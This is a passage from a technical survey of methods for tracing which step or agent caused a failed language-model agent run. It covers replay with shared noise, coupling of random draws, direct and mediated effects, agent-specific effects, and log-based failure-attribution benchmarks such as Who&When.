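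If the later noise is kept the same, redrawing step 1 leaves both the retrieval and the tool call at 1, so the effect is exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives a 0 half the time, and the tool call then copies it, so the effect is still −0.50. An inert step always scores zero on this measure. The retrieval also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, so a zero doesn't prove that a step is inert.

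Mahale then applied both methods of choosing a step to 60 runs of the chain. The point-of-commitment rule chose the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect under the same noise in 52 runs. Mahale does not conclude that Shah's rule is wrong, because it identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which need not be the step that had the largest effect on it.

Another weakness of Shah's rule is that it considers whether an effect differs from zero but ignores its size. The tool call's effect is a tenth of the retrieval's, and it takes a few dozen re-runs to distinguish it from zero. With ten re-runs, the rule would usually pick the retrieval instead. The number of re-runs also matters for the refund. If the agent failed to make the payment call 2% of the time after deciding to, a few hundred re-runs would reveal this, and the rule would then pick the payment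 call instead of the decision. Anyone using the rule should therefore set a minimum effect size in advance.

### Steps where the agent always does the same thing

Redrawing an action shows zero effect at any step where the policy always chooses the same action, so Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the recorded one. If it never differed, the zero means that the experiment did not test the step.

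The investigator can force a different action instead. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, excludes the recorded action when it draws an alternative. The result then depends on how the method draws the alternatives.

Another option is to supply a corrected action. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for three corrections to each step of a failed run, and give the step a score of 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success. This shows whether a better action could have made the run succeed, which is useful for repairs, but the agent might never have chosen that action. The score also does not distinguish a correction that nearly always works from one that succeeded by chance.

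CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, but it re-ran only the programming tasks, where it could execute the code. For arithmetic, web search and medical browsing, which account for 354 of the repairs, it predicted the outcome instead.

### Why replay is not exact

Using the same later noise requires controlling all of the randomness. Setting the model's temperature to zero is not enough, even though the model then always picks the most probable next *token*, a word or piece of a word. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

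The cause was other people's requests, which the server processes in the same batch. The batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can change the total slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may then differ.

When the researchers used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which one request for exact reproducibility slowed the whole batch and cut output by 56%. The slowdown may explain why engineers mostly use such software only for debugging.

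Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, replays exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Mahale advises replaying the agent with nothing changed and ignoring any effect smaller than the variation this produces.

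The tools and files around the model can also differ when a run is repeated. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model, using a scripted agent whose tools failed at random. They saved the system at 24 points, restored each save, and compared what followed with the original run. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%. They diverged because the saves had not recorded how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the saves included that position, every restored run matched the original.

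Five copies restored from each save had always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Checking the final score would not have revealed it either, because the scripted agent retried failed calls and always reached the same result.

### Sharing noise between runs that diverge

Even with perfect control of the random numbers, it is not obvious what "the same noise" means after the two runs diverge. Suppose the agent looked up the refund rules in the altered run but not in the original, and now chooses among three actions:

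| Action | Original run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the refund | 50% | 30% |
| Ask a manager | 30% | 30% |
| Refuse | 20% | 40% |

With independent draws, the two runs would choose the same action 32% of the time. *Quantile coupling* uses the same random point on a line for both runs, as in the parcel example, and they then agree 60% of the time. They could agree more often, but "grant" has a smaller share of the line in one run than in the other, which shifts every later boundary. As a result, often only one run asks a manager, even though that action is equally likely in both.

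*Maximal coupling* keeps the original action as often as the new probabilities allow. If the original action was to ask a manager or refuse, the altered run always repeats it. If it was to grant the refund, the altered run repeats it 60% of the time and otherwise refuses. The runs now agree 80% of the time, and they can't agree more often because 20% of the probability has moved from granting to refusing.

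Mahale recommends maximal coupling because its advantage grows with the number of options, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. If 18% of the probability moves to other options, maximal coupling picks the same option in both runs 82% of the time, however many options there are. In Mahale's synthetic tests, agreement under quantile coupling fell from 63% with 32 options to 0.4% with 100,000. Maximal coupling needs the probabilities from both runs, so the investigator must store or recompute the original ones.

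However, more agreement between runs does not make a counterfactual more accurate. All these couplings reproduce the same probabilities, so choosing between them requires the same kind of assumption as choosing a causal model for the two servers. With a language model, there is one way to settle the choice, because the noise comes from a random number generator in known software. If the log records the random numbers and the sampling method, there is a good case for using that method, even if another would make the runs agree more often.

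The Gumbel-Max method falls between the other two, with 75% agreement in the refund example. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to text and reports that it needs very little extra memory. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Luck, Different Choice* that its agreement has a lower limit that does not depend on the number of tokens. When 18% of the probability moves, the limit is about 69%. The method also works without the other run's probabilities.

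Surio and colleagues used Gumbel noise on real language-model agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They tied each random draw to its turn, line and position, so that even if a message was longer in one run, both runs used the same noise at the start of the next line. If the draws had come from one continuous sequence, a single extra word would have misaligned the noise between the two runs from that point on.

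They want to train agents, which requires knowing whether each decision helped or hurt. Comparing runs with independent noise gave the wrong answer for 21.7% of decisions, and sharing the noise reduced this to 6.9%. Their search tool always returns the same documents for the same query, which a live website may not do. Sharing noise makes estimates more precise only if the outcomes of the paired runs tend to rise and fall together, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample to the claim that it always reduces variance.

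### Replay studies on working agents

Most of the evidence for Shah's and Mahale's methods comes from artificial cases. Shah checked the estimates against synthetic causal models and used mocked tools in the demonstrations. Mahale used the planted chain and synthetic probabilities, and published a plan for an experiment on a live system but did not run the experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed other replay methods and found none that reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

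The most detailed study of working agents is *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026). They took 47 failed runs in which coding agents tried to fix real software bugs, and restarted them from many different steps, producing 15,576 continuations. To restore each step, they re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the system and compared every result with the record. They could restore 74% of the runs they tried and dropped the rest.

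At each step they estimated the agent's chance of success if it continued from there. A step's responsibility is the drop in this chance from just before its action to just after. In a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so dividing each drop by that starting chance gives shares that total 1. A negative share means the step raised the chance of success.

This comparison also gives an inert step no credit, without needing shared noise. On Mahale's chain, the average outcome is 0.5 both before and after step 1, so that step contributes nothing. The retrieval raises the average to 0.95, step 3 leaves it there, and the tool call raises it to 1. Fresh noise is misleading only when we compare the re-runs with the recorded outcome, which partly reflects chance in that one run. We still need shared noise to determine whether the recorded run would have ended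 differently.

Dividing responsibility by the drop in the chance of success gives later steps more of it when two mistakes matter only together. In Shah's two-step example, the first mistake lowers the chance of success from 91% to 70%, and the second lowers it to 0. The second mistake would get 77% of the responsibility, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally.

In 17 of the 47 failures, one drop in the agent's chance of success accounted for at least half the loss. In the other 30, the agent lost its chance gradually over several steps. The largest drop usually came early, typically 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and began focusing on the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

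Even with about 330 continuations per run, it was hard to identify a single decisive step. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They were more confident in the *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. They found one in all 47 runs, typically six steps after the largest drop in that chance. It resembles Shah's point of commitment, but its threshold stays fixed as the number of re-runs grows.

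Each late drop may be partly due to a shortage of steps, since a restarted agent had only the steps that remained in the original run. Shen and colleagues gave the agent its full allowance of steps in ten runs, and in six of them the decisive step moved by no more than three steps. They also chose tasks that the agent sometimes solves, because its chance of success can't drop on a task it always fails.

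Tests that force an agent to change an action need a control, which Canale and Soulis (2026) add in *ReplayRCA*. They gave language models the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated retail office and asked each model to replace one action. They restarted the agent five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, as a placebo. When they repeated the agent's original action at a random step, 27.7% of the re-runs succeeded although nothing had changed. Without the placebo, an investigator could easily have credited those successes to a useless correction.

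In one of these runs, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing the email led to success in all five re-runs, compared with one in five with the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its re-runs succeeded, compared with three in five with the placebo. The best model's corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo at the same steps. Canale and Soulis note that changing an action at one step can repair a run even if the trouble began at another. Many of the repairs made the agent read something it had skipped.

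Replay is harder when an agent operates ordinary software through its screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) repeats an agent's saved actions to return it to an earlier step, but small differences in timing can make the screen differ from the recording. The study retried each replay up to three times and excluded runs that still could not be replayed. Like the coding study, it therefore covers only reproducible failures, which may have different causes from the rest.

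## Separating an action's direct effect from its effect through later decisions

Re-running an agent from a changed step measures the step's total effect, including the effects of everything the agent then does differently. A retrieval might matter because the outcome depends directly on what it returned, or because it changed a later tool call. If it matters only through the tool call, a better check on that call may be enough to prevent the next failure.

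### Pinning the later actions

Mahale separates these two effects by re-running the changed step in two ways. In one set of re-runs, the later actions respond to the change, with the noise kept as recorded. In the other, the investigator pins every later action at what the agent did in the recorded run. The pinned re-runs give the *direct effect* of step k:

DE(k) = E[Y | do(a<sub>k</sub> := a′<sub>k</sub>, later actions := their recorded values)] − y

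Here a′<sub>k</sub> is the redrawn action and y is the recorded outcome. The *mediated effect* is the rest of the total effect, TE(k) − DE(k).

In Mahale's planted chain, the outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the tool call's value, and the tool call usually copies the retrieval. Both were 1 in the recorded run, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval gives a 0 half the time:

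| Redrawn retrieval | Outcome if the tool call responds | Outcome if the tool call stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Effect | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The retrieval's total effect is −0.50 and its direct effect is −0.25, so the mediated effect is also −0.25. The tool call's effect of −0.05 is entirely direct because no action follows it.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first presented in 2001), calls this a *natural* direct effect because the later variables keep the values they would have had without the change. A *controlled* direct effect fixes them at values the investigator chooses. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would take no aspirin without it. It does have a controlled direct effect if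 we fix the patient's aspirin intake at some dose.

The natural direct effect helps explain what caused a past outcome, while the controlled direct effect is more useful for deciding what to change. Pearl notes that natural direct effects are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the treatment. A software agent can run twice from the same point, but the two runs must also share the same noise. Shah left direct effects for later work because matching the noise is difficult once the agent's contexts diverge between the runs.

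An investigator can also separate the effect of an agent's memory from the effect of its changes to its surroundings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp class the effect of editing only the message history as a controlled direct effect. They describe an experiment in which replacing parts of an agent's record of a repeated game with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The ChainSWE benchmark instead varies the state of the files. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they started from the results of their earlier repairs.

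### When the two effects cancel

In a tenth of runs, the planted chain's tool call produces the opposite of the retrieval's value. Suppose the retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, giving an outcome of 0.5. If we change the retrieval to 0 and keep the noise the same, the tool call becomes 1. The outcome is still 0.5, so the retrieval's total effect in this run is zero.

If we pin the tool call at 0 instead, changing the retrieval lowers the outcome from 0.5 to 0. Since the redraw changes the retrieval only half the time, the direct effect is −0.25, and the mediated effect is +0.25. Mahale tested 18 runs of this kind. The total effect was zero in all of them, although the direct effect averaged about 0.25 in size. More re-runs would not have changed this, because the two effects cancel exactly.

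The effects cancel exactly only if the retrieval and the tool call count equally towards the outcome, but partial cancellation can also mislead. If the retrieval counted for 60% of the outcome, its total effect in this run would be −0.10 and its direct effect −0.30. An investigator who looked only at the total would underestimate the direct effect by two thirds.

### Pinned actions that the agent would rarely take

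A direct effect depends on runs that the agent might almost never produce on its own. When the redrawn retrieval is 0, pinning the tool call at 1 forces a combination that the chain produces only 10% of the time. When the redraw leaves the retrieval at 1, the tool call has a 90% chance of being 1 without pinning.

Averaging these two probabilities gives 50%, and it would still give 50% if the tool call copied the retrieval 99% of the time. Mahale therefore recommends reporting the two probabilities separately. If the pinned actions are unlikely after the change, the investigator should treat the mediated effect as a range of possible values.

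The problem is more obvious in the refund example. If we change the agent's decision to "refuse" but hold its later actions fixed, the agent refuses the refund, pays it anyway, and writes a confirmation. The calculation correctly shows that the decision had no direct effect on the payment, but we learn little from it about how an agent that refused would behave. The Halpern-Pearl definition has a similar weakness in the assassin example, where applying it means supposing that the assassin poisons a drink that contains the antidote.

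Experiments on language models suggest that unnatural changes can give unreliable results. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. In decision-making tasks, inserting text that the model would not have written itself had smaller and less stable effects than letting the model rewrite that part of its reasoning.

Macar and colleagues also found that models often restore a deleted plan, so deleting it once has little effect, but removing it completely has a large one. They therefore count how many redraws it takes to eliminate a sentence's content. Using mediation analysis, they found that a hint in the prompt can gradually influence the reasoning without the model ever mentioning it, and that this influence persists after the hint is removed. Because the influence is spread over many sentences, holding a single sentence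 fixed would miss it.

### When the two effects oppose each other

One summary is the *share mediated*, the size of the mediated effect divided by the size of the total effect. In the first run of the planted chain, the retrieval's share is 0.25/0.50, or 50%. The ratio is not a share when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs, which statisticians call *inconsistent mediation*.

Suppose an agent assessing a loan application retrieves a document that supports approval, but the document also causes a later check to raise a flag. Mahale works through a chain with this structure:

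outcome = 0.2 × retrieval − 0.8 × check

In the recorded run, both values are 1, so the outcome is −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval removes the document half the time:

- If the check can respond, removing the document also removes the flag, and the outcome becomes 0. The average is −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30.
- If we pin the flag, removing the document only removes its support for approval, and the outcome becomes −0.8. The average is −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10.
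- The mediated effect is therefore +0.40.

The "share" mediated is 0.40/0.30 = 4/3, or 133%. A step that influences the outcome only through later actions has a share of 100%, so ranking by share would put the document above that step. When the direct effect opposes the total effect, the ratio equals 1 + |DE|/|TE|, which has no upper limit.

The ratio can also be too high when the direct effect is larger than the mediated effect. A direct effect of −0.4 and a mediated effect of +0.3 give a total of −0.1 and a mediated share of 300%. Mahale now calculates the share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total and is no larger in magnitude, and reports how many steps this excludes. Steps with no effect have no share either. Reporting both effects with their signs is simpler, and it also lets a developer see that removing the document would lose some legitimate support for the application.

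Pearl discusses the same problem in medicine, using the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which can themselves cause clots, so its total effect on clotting could be small even if its direct effect is harmful.

Log statistics alone cannot show that an effect is mediated. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood explain in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* (2000) that mediation and confounding are statistically identical. In the loan example, flags might be common after this retrieval because the retrieval causes them, or because a suspicious application causes both the retrieval and the flags. Re-running the agent with a different retrieval can distinguish these explanations.

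### Effects through other agents

When several agents act, an investigator may also want to know through whose later decisions an action affected the outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a clinician who could override the recommendation accepts it, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because E is so unsuitable that the clinician would have overridden it with something that worked.

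Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these possibilities with an *agent-specific effect*. To find the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of the run, all with the same noise:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C, but the clinician takes the actions from version 1. The AI's later actions come from version 2.

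The effect through the clinician is the outcome of version 3 minus the recorded outcome. It is zero if the clinician would have acted the same way after either recommendation.

A more traditional *path-specific effect* switches off some causal links and leaves others on, but it can give strange results here. If we switch off the recommendation's influence on the patient's next state, a clinician who ignores the AI and looks only at the patient always scores zero, even though a different first treatment could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. If we leave that link on, a clinician who never overrides the AI can score above zero because E is a better treatment.

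Triantafyllou and colleagues tested both measures in the sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag used. In each round, the AI chose one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician could replace that combination with another. The goal was to discharge the patient or keep them alive for 20 rounds. To give the clinician reasons to intervene, the researchers trained the AI on a version of the simulator that overstated the benefits of antibiotics and understated those of vasopressors. They also varied the clinician's trust in the AI.

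For each level of trust, they collected 100 failed treatments and looked for single changes of action that would have had at least an 80% chance of preventing the failure, finding 9,197 in total. Even with trust set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of the changes to the AI's actions had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. It would therefore often be wrong to credit the whole improvement to a better recommendation.

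As trust rose, the average effect through the clinician fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. The path-specific effect remained positive even then. This supports the new measure, although the test is fairly easy to pass because a clinician who never intervenes cannot transmit an effect.

### Splitting an effect between agents and the world

In a later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues split an action's whole effect into a part that passes through all the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the world. Let a be the recorded action and b the later actions in the recorded run. Let a′ be the alternative action and b′ the later actions that would have followed it. The total counterfactual effect is then

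Y(a′, b′) − Y(a, b) = [Y(a, b′) − Y(a, b)] + [Y(a′, b′) − Y(a, b′)]

with each term averaged over the noise that fits the trace. The first bracket is the part through the agents. It keeps the original action but has everyone act afterwards as if it had changed. The second bracket adds the action's influence on the world, such as the treatment's effect on the patient's body. Triantafyllou and colleagues write this second part as minus a *reverse state-specific effect*, because they define that effect as the change from a′ back to a while the later actions stay at b′.

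Mahale's method changes the action first and the later actions second, so it passes through Y(a′, b) instead of Y(a, b′). The two orders can give opposite answers. Suppose two agents approve a refund, the second always copies the first, and we ask what would have happened if the first had refused. The shop would not have paid, so the total effect is −1:

| Approvals needed | What changes first | Part through the second agent | Remaining part |
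|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | Second agent's action | 0 | −1 |
| Either one | First agent's action | −1 | 0 |
| Both | Second agent's action | −1 | 0 |
| Both | First agent's action | 0 | −1 |

When either approval is enough, the first change does nothing and the second accounts for the whole effect. When both are necessary, the first change stops the payment and the second adds nothing. Both orders are arithmetically correct, but an investigator who reports that an effect passed "entirely through the other agent" should say which order they used. Averaging the two orders would assign −0.5 to each part of the effect.

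Pearl proved both versions of the formula for direct and indirect effects, and showed that the order in which the two effects are calculated makes no difference in linear models. The planted chain's outcome is a simple average, which is linear, so its retrieval has a direct effect of −0.25 and an indirect effect of −0.25 in either order.

### A failed sepsis treatment, step by step

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the formula to the simulated sepsis patient whose treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. The effect divides as follows:

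- **Through later decisions:** 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. If the patient had received the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and clinician had then acted as they would have after the override, the treatment would have succeeded 37.4% of the time.
- **Through the patient's state:** 0.446, or 54.4%. This is the further improvement from giving vasopressors at step 10.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the effect that passes through later decisions between the AI and the clinician. They define a group's value as the effect that passes through its members' later actions while everyone else repeats their recorded actions. This attributes about 26.5% of the total effect to the AI's later recommendations and about 19.1% to the clinician's own later decisions. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses might be blamed only for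 the 73.5% not attributed to the AI.

They divide the second part among the patient's later states by *intrinsic contribution*, which measures how much each state reduces the uncertainty about the effect. The calculation has three stages:

1. Draw many sets of noise that fit the trace, and measure how much the difference between Y(a, b′) and Y(a′, b′) varies.
2. Move forward through the run, and measure how much of this variance disappears once the noise at each step is also known.
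3. Give each state a share of the effect in proportion to the variance it removed.

In this case, the patient's state at step 13 accounts for almost the whole share. Knowing what that state would have been after the override would remove nearly all the uncertainty about the size of this part of the effect, while knowing the earlier states would help much less.

This method divides the variance of an effect among states, so a state's share doesn't always reflect how much of the effect passes through it. If nothing after step 10 were random, there would be no variance, and every state would receive zero even if the whole effect passed through the patient's condition.

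The researchers repeated the analysis on 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions, each with an effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the AI and the clinician did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, so the Shapley value is needed to divide the joint effect between them. As trust in the AI rose, the clinician's share fell to zero and the AI's share grew. For the intrinsic contributions, the researchers examined 437 actions whose effect through the patient's state was large and uncertain enough. For most of these actions, only a few states had a significant share.

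### A language model directing two couriers

In the second experiment, a language model instructed two couriers, trained by reinforcement learning, to collect and deliver objects in a grid world. Crossing a coloured cell incurred a random penalty, which was much smaller if the courier was carrying an object of the same colour. In the recorded run, both couriers collected and delivered pink objects, earning a total of 183.2.

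Triantafyllou and colleagues then made the second courier disobey and pick up a green object. In response, the language model sent the courier to the green delivery point, along a route with green cells. In one sampled version of this run, the total was 199.0. To isolate the part of the effect that passed through the agents, they calculated the penalties as if the courier were still carrying the pink object. In that sample, the penalty for the green cells would have been 190 instead of 55, and the total would have been 64.

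Before later rewards are discounted, the new route therefore lowered the total by 119.2, and carrying an object that matched the cells raised it by 135. The overall improvement is only 15.8 because these two large effects mostly cancel, so percentages would be as misleading here as in the loan example.

The Shapley value assigned the whole effect through the agents to the second courier. The first courier received none of it because its behaviour did not change. The language model also received none, even though its new instruction sent the second courier along the green route. Its instructions affect the world only if a courier acts on them, and the method sets the courier's actions separately. The measure therefore identifies the agent whose actions carried the effect, which may not be the agent that decided on them. To find the decision, an investigator would have to change the instruction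 itself.

In a further test, Triantafyllou and colleagues made the language model tell the second courier to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but now all of it passed through the agents, specifically the second courier, and none directly through the world. The same change in reward can therefore have different explanations, depending on which action the investigator changes.

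### Assumptions behind the split

An agent-specific effect is harder to estimate than an average total effect, which an experiment can measure by changing the action at random. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no such experiment can determine even the average agent-specific effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The calculation requires two values of the next state, one that the responding agents see and one that leads to the outcome, and no single run contains both.

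Assuming noise monotonicity and independent noise terms resolves this. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, the estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed probability that each agent would move at random was off by up to 5 percentage points.

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed the grid world to satisfy these assumptions, and the true effects fell within the standard errors of their estimates. In the sepsis simulator, where the true order of the patient's states is unknown, five other randomly chosen orders produced similar average patterns. This similarity supports the finding about trust, but not necessarily the exact split for one patient.

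Computing time is another limit, because the Shapley value requires many altered runs. In the grid world, the language model took up more than 90% of each run's simulation time. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest replacing single estimates with bounds when the causal assumptions are doubtful.

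## Attributing failures and actions by reading logs without re-running the agent

Re-running an agent is often impractical. The developer may have replaced the model, the websites it read may have changed, or each re-run may cost too much. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the responsible agent and step from the log alone, a task known as *failure attribution*. This is cheaper than using a replay tool such as Shah's, but someone has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, whereas a replay tool can test it.

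### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task and a dataset for it, Who&When. Given the log of a failed run in which several language-model agents took turns, a method must name one agent and one step. The dataset contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require work such as browsing the web. An algorithm assembled a team for each question in 126 of these attempts, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps.

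Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed. They judged the effect of a correction by reading the log, without testing it, so a method's accuracy on Who&When measures how often it agrees with the experts.

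Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

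With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the log all at once was the best way to identify the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was the best way to identify the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, reading all at once found the right step about 13% of the time, below the 19% expected from guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods had a step-level accuracy close to zero.

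The methods were more useful for finding patterns across runs. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. This could help a developer decide which agent to improve, even though the individual diagnoses were unreliable.

### Following an error through the log

If a research agent reports a wrong number and a writing agent repeats it, both steps look wrong, but only the first introduced the error. Several newer methods try to separate causes from symptoms by working out which steps used results from earlier steps.

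Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, do this with a system called CHIEF:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used.
2. The model writes a standard of success for each subtask, because the log shows only whether the final answer was right.
3. Working backwards from the end, the model checks the subtasks, then the agents, then the individual steps against these standards. Those that fall short become suspects.
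4. The system drops any suspect that only passed on an earlier error, or whose error a later step corrected.

CHIEF has a separate rule for agents stuck in a loop. If the planning agent keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, the planner is responsible. If the planner tries new approaches but the agent carrying them out keeps failing, that agent is responsible.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual questions to build the graph. It links an earlier step to a later one only if a language model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. To test a suspected step, it corrects the log up to that step, leaves the rest as recorded, and has a model predict the outcome.

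Requiring an error to be both necessary and sufficient for a failure removes many coincidences, but it can also remove real causes. If either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, neither was necessary, and if the failure required both, neither was sufficient. In both cases, a model that answered every question correctly would link neither error to the failure.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that focuses on how errors spread. EMFA starts at the step where the wrong answer appears and traces back through the information that led to it. A language model then reads forward through the steps on that path, marking where an error enters, where later steps pass it on or change it, and where one corrects it. EMFA searches separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves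 without making progress. Each search produces up to two suspected causes, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

Without the search for spreading errors, EMFA's step-level accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on the short logs and from 33% to 2% on the long ones. Without the search for loops, it fell to 33% on the short logs but hardly changed on the long ones. In the last stage, which Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, a model judges what would have happened in a hypothetical run, but the agent is not re-run to check.

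### Learning from many logs

Another approach combines Shapley values with *causal discovery*, which uses patterns across many logs to infer which variables influence which others. Shapley values require the chance of failure for every combination of errors, but a single log shows only one combination. An investigator can use the resulting causal graph to estimate the chances for the other combinations from other runs, while adjusting for common causes such as difficult questions.

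Suppose a team has a researcher and a writer, and the adjusted chance of failure is 10% if neither makes a mistake, 50% if only the researcher does, 30% if only the writer does, and 100% if both do. In a run where both made mistakes, the researcher's mistake adds 40 percentage points if we count it first and 70 if we count it second, so its Shapley value is 55. The writer's is 35. But if the graph leaves out question difficulty, which causes both mistakes and failures, these values will probably be too high. They also describe an average over many runs, which may not fit this one.

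*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to attribute failures from logs alone, using labels produced by re-running agents. For each failed run, a language model sees the trace, any error messages and the correct answer. Going one step at a time from the start, it proposes a small correction that does not give the answer away, and the researchers re-run everything that follows. They label the first step whose correction leads to success. They also corrupt one random step in each successful run, and label that step if the run then fails.

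This produced TracerTraj, a collection of more than 2,000 labelled traces. The researchers used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding the model for naming the right agent and step. Giving the model's diagnoses to working multi-agent systems as feedback improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%.

However, stopping at the first success favours early steps, because a re-run may succeed by chance. In Canale and Soulis's replay experiment, 27.7% of re-runs succeeded when nothing had changed. If every re-run had that chance of success, useless corrections would still place the label on one of the first three steps 62% of the time.

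Regenerating the whole run can also change the steps before a planted error. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the newer dataset Who&When Pro avoids this by replaying the recorded steps that come before the error. It has 12,326 labels.

### Current accuracy

Liao and colleagues compared methods on Who&When without giving them the correct answers to the questions. The table shows the percentage of logs for which each method named the right agent or step:

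| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| All at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| AgenTracer | 64% | 21% | 64% | 37% |
| CHIEF | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

The best methods now find the right agent about three-quarters of the time. They find the right step about half the time in short logs and a third of the time in long ones. It is less clear which method is best. Wang, Wu and colleagues report higher figures for CHIEF than those in this table, including 52% for finding the right step in short logs. In the long logs, EMFA finds the right step in two more logs than CHIEF, out of 58.

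EMFA's results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Three newer open-weight models did worse in the same system, but Liao and colleagues did not test EMFA with the strongest current models.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step-level accuracy, but on a different test, TracerTraj. It describes a neural network trained to represent each step using the steps before and after it and the record of the agent that took it. The network identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% and 22.4% for AgenTracer. These figures are not comparable with the Who&When results because TracerTraj includes planted errors, which may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

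### Two definitions of the decisive step

Accuracy also depends on what the labels mean. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, instead of the earliest step whose correction would have prevented it. The two definitions give different answers for this run:

1. A research agent reports that a product costs $40, when it really costs $50.
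2. A checking agent, whose job is to compare prices with the supplier's website, approves the figure.
3. A writing agent puts $40 in a quotation.
4. A sending agent emails the quotation to the customer.

Under the Who&When definition, the research agent is responsible because correcting step 1 would have produced the right quotation. But the checking agent could still have caught the mistake at step 2. If the last two agents had no way to check the price, failure became inevitable at that step, and the checking agent is responsible under a definition based on when failure became inevitable. In this case, a method that always gave the right answer under one definition would name the wrong agent and the wrong step under the other.

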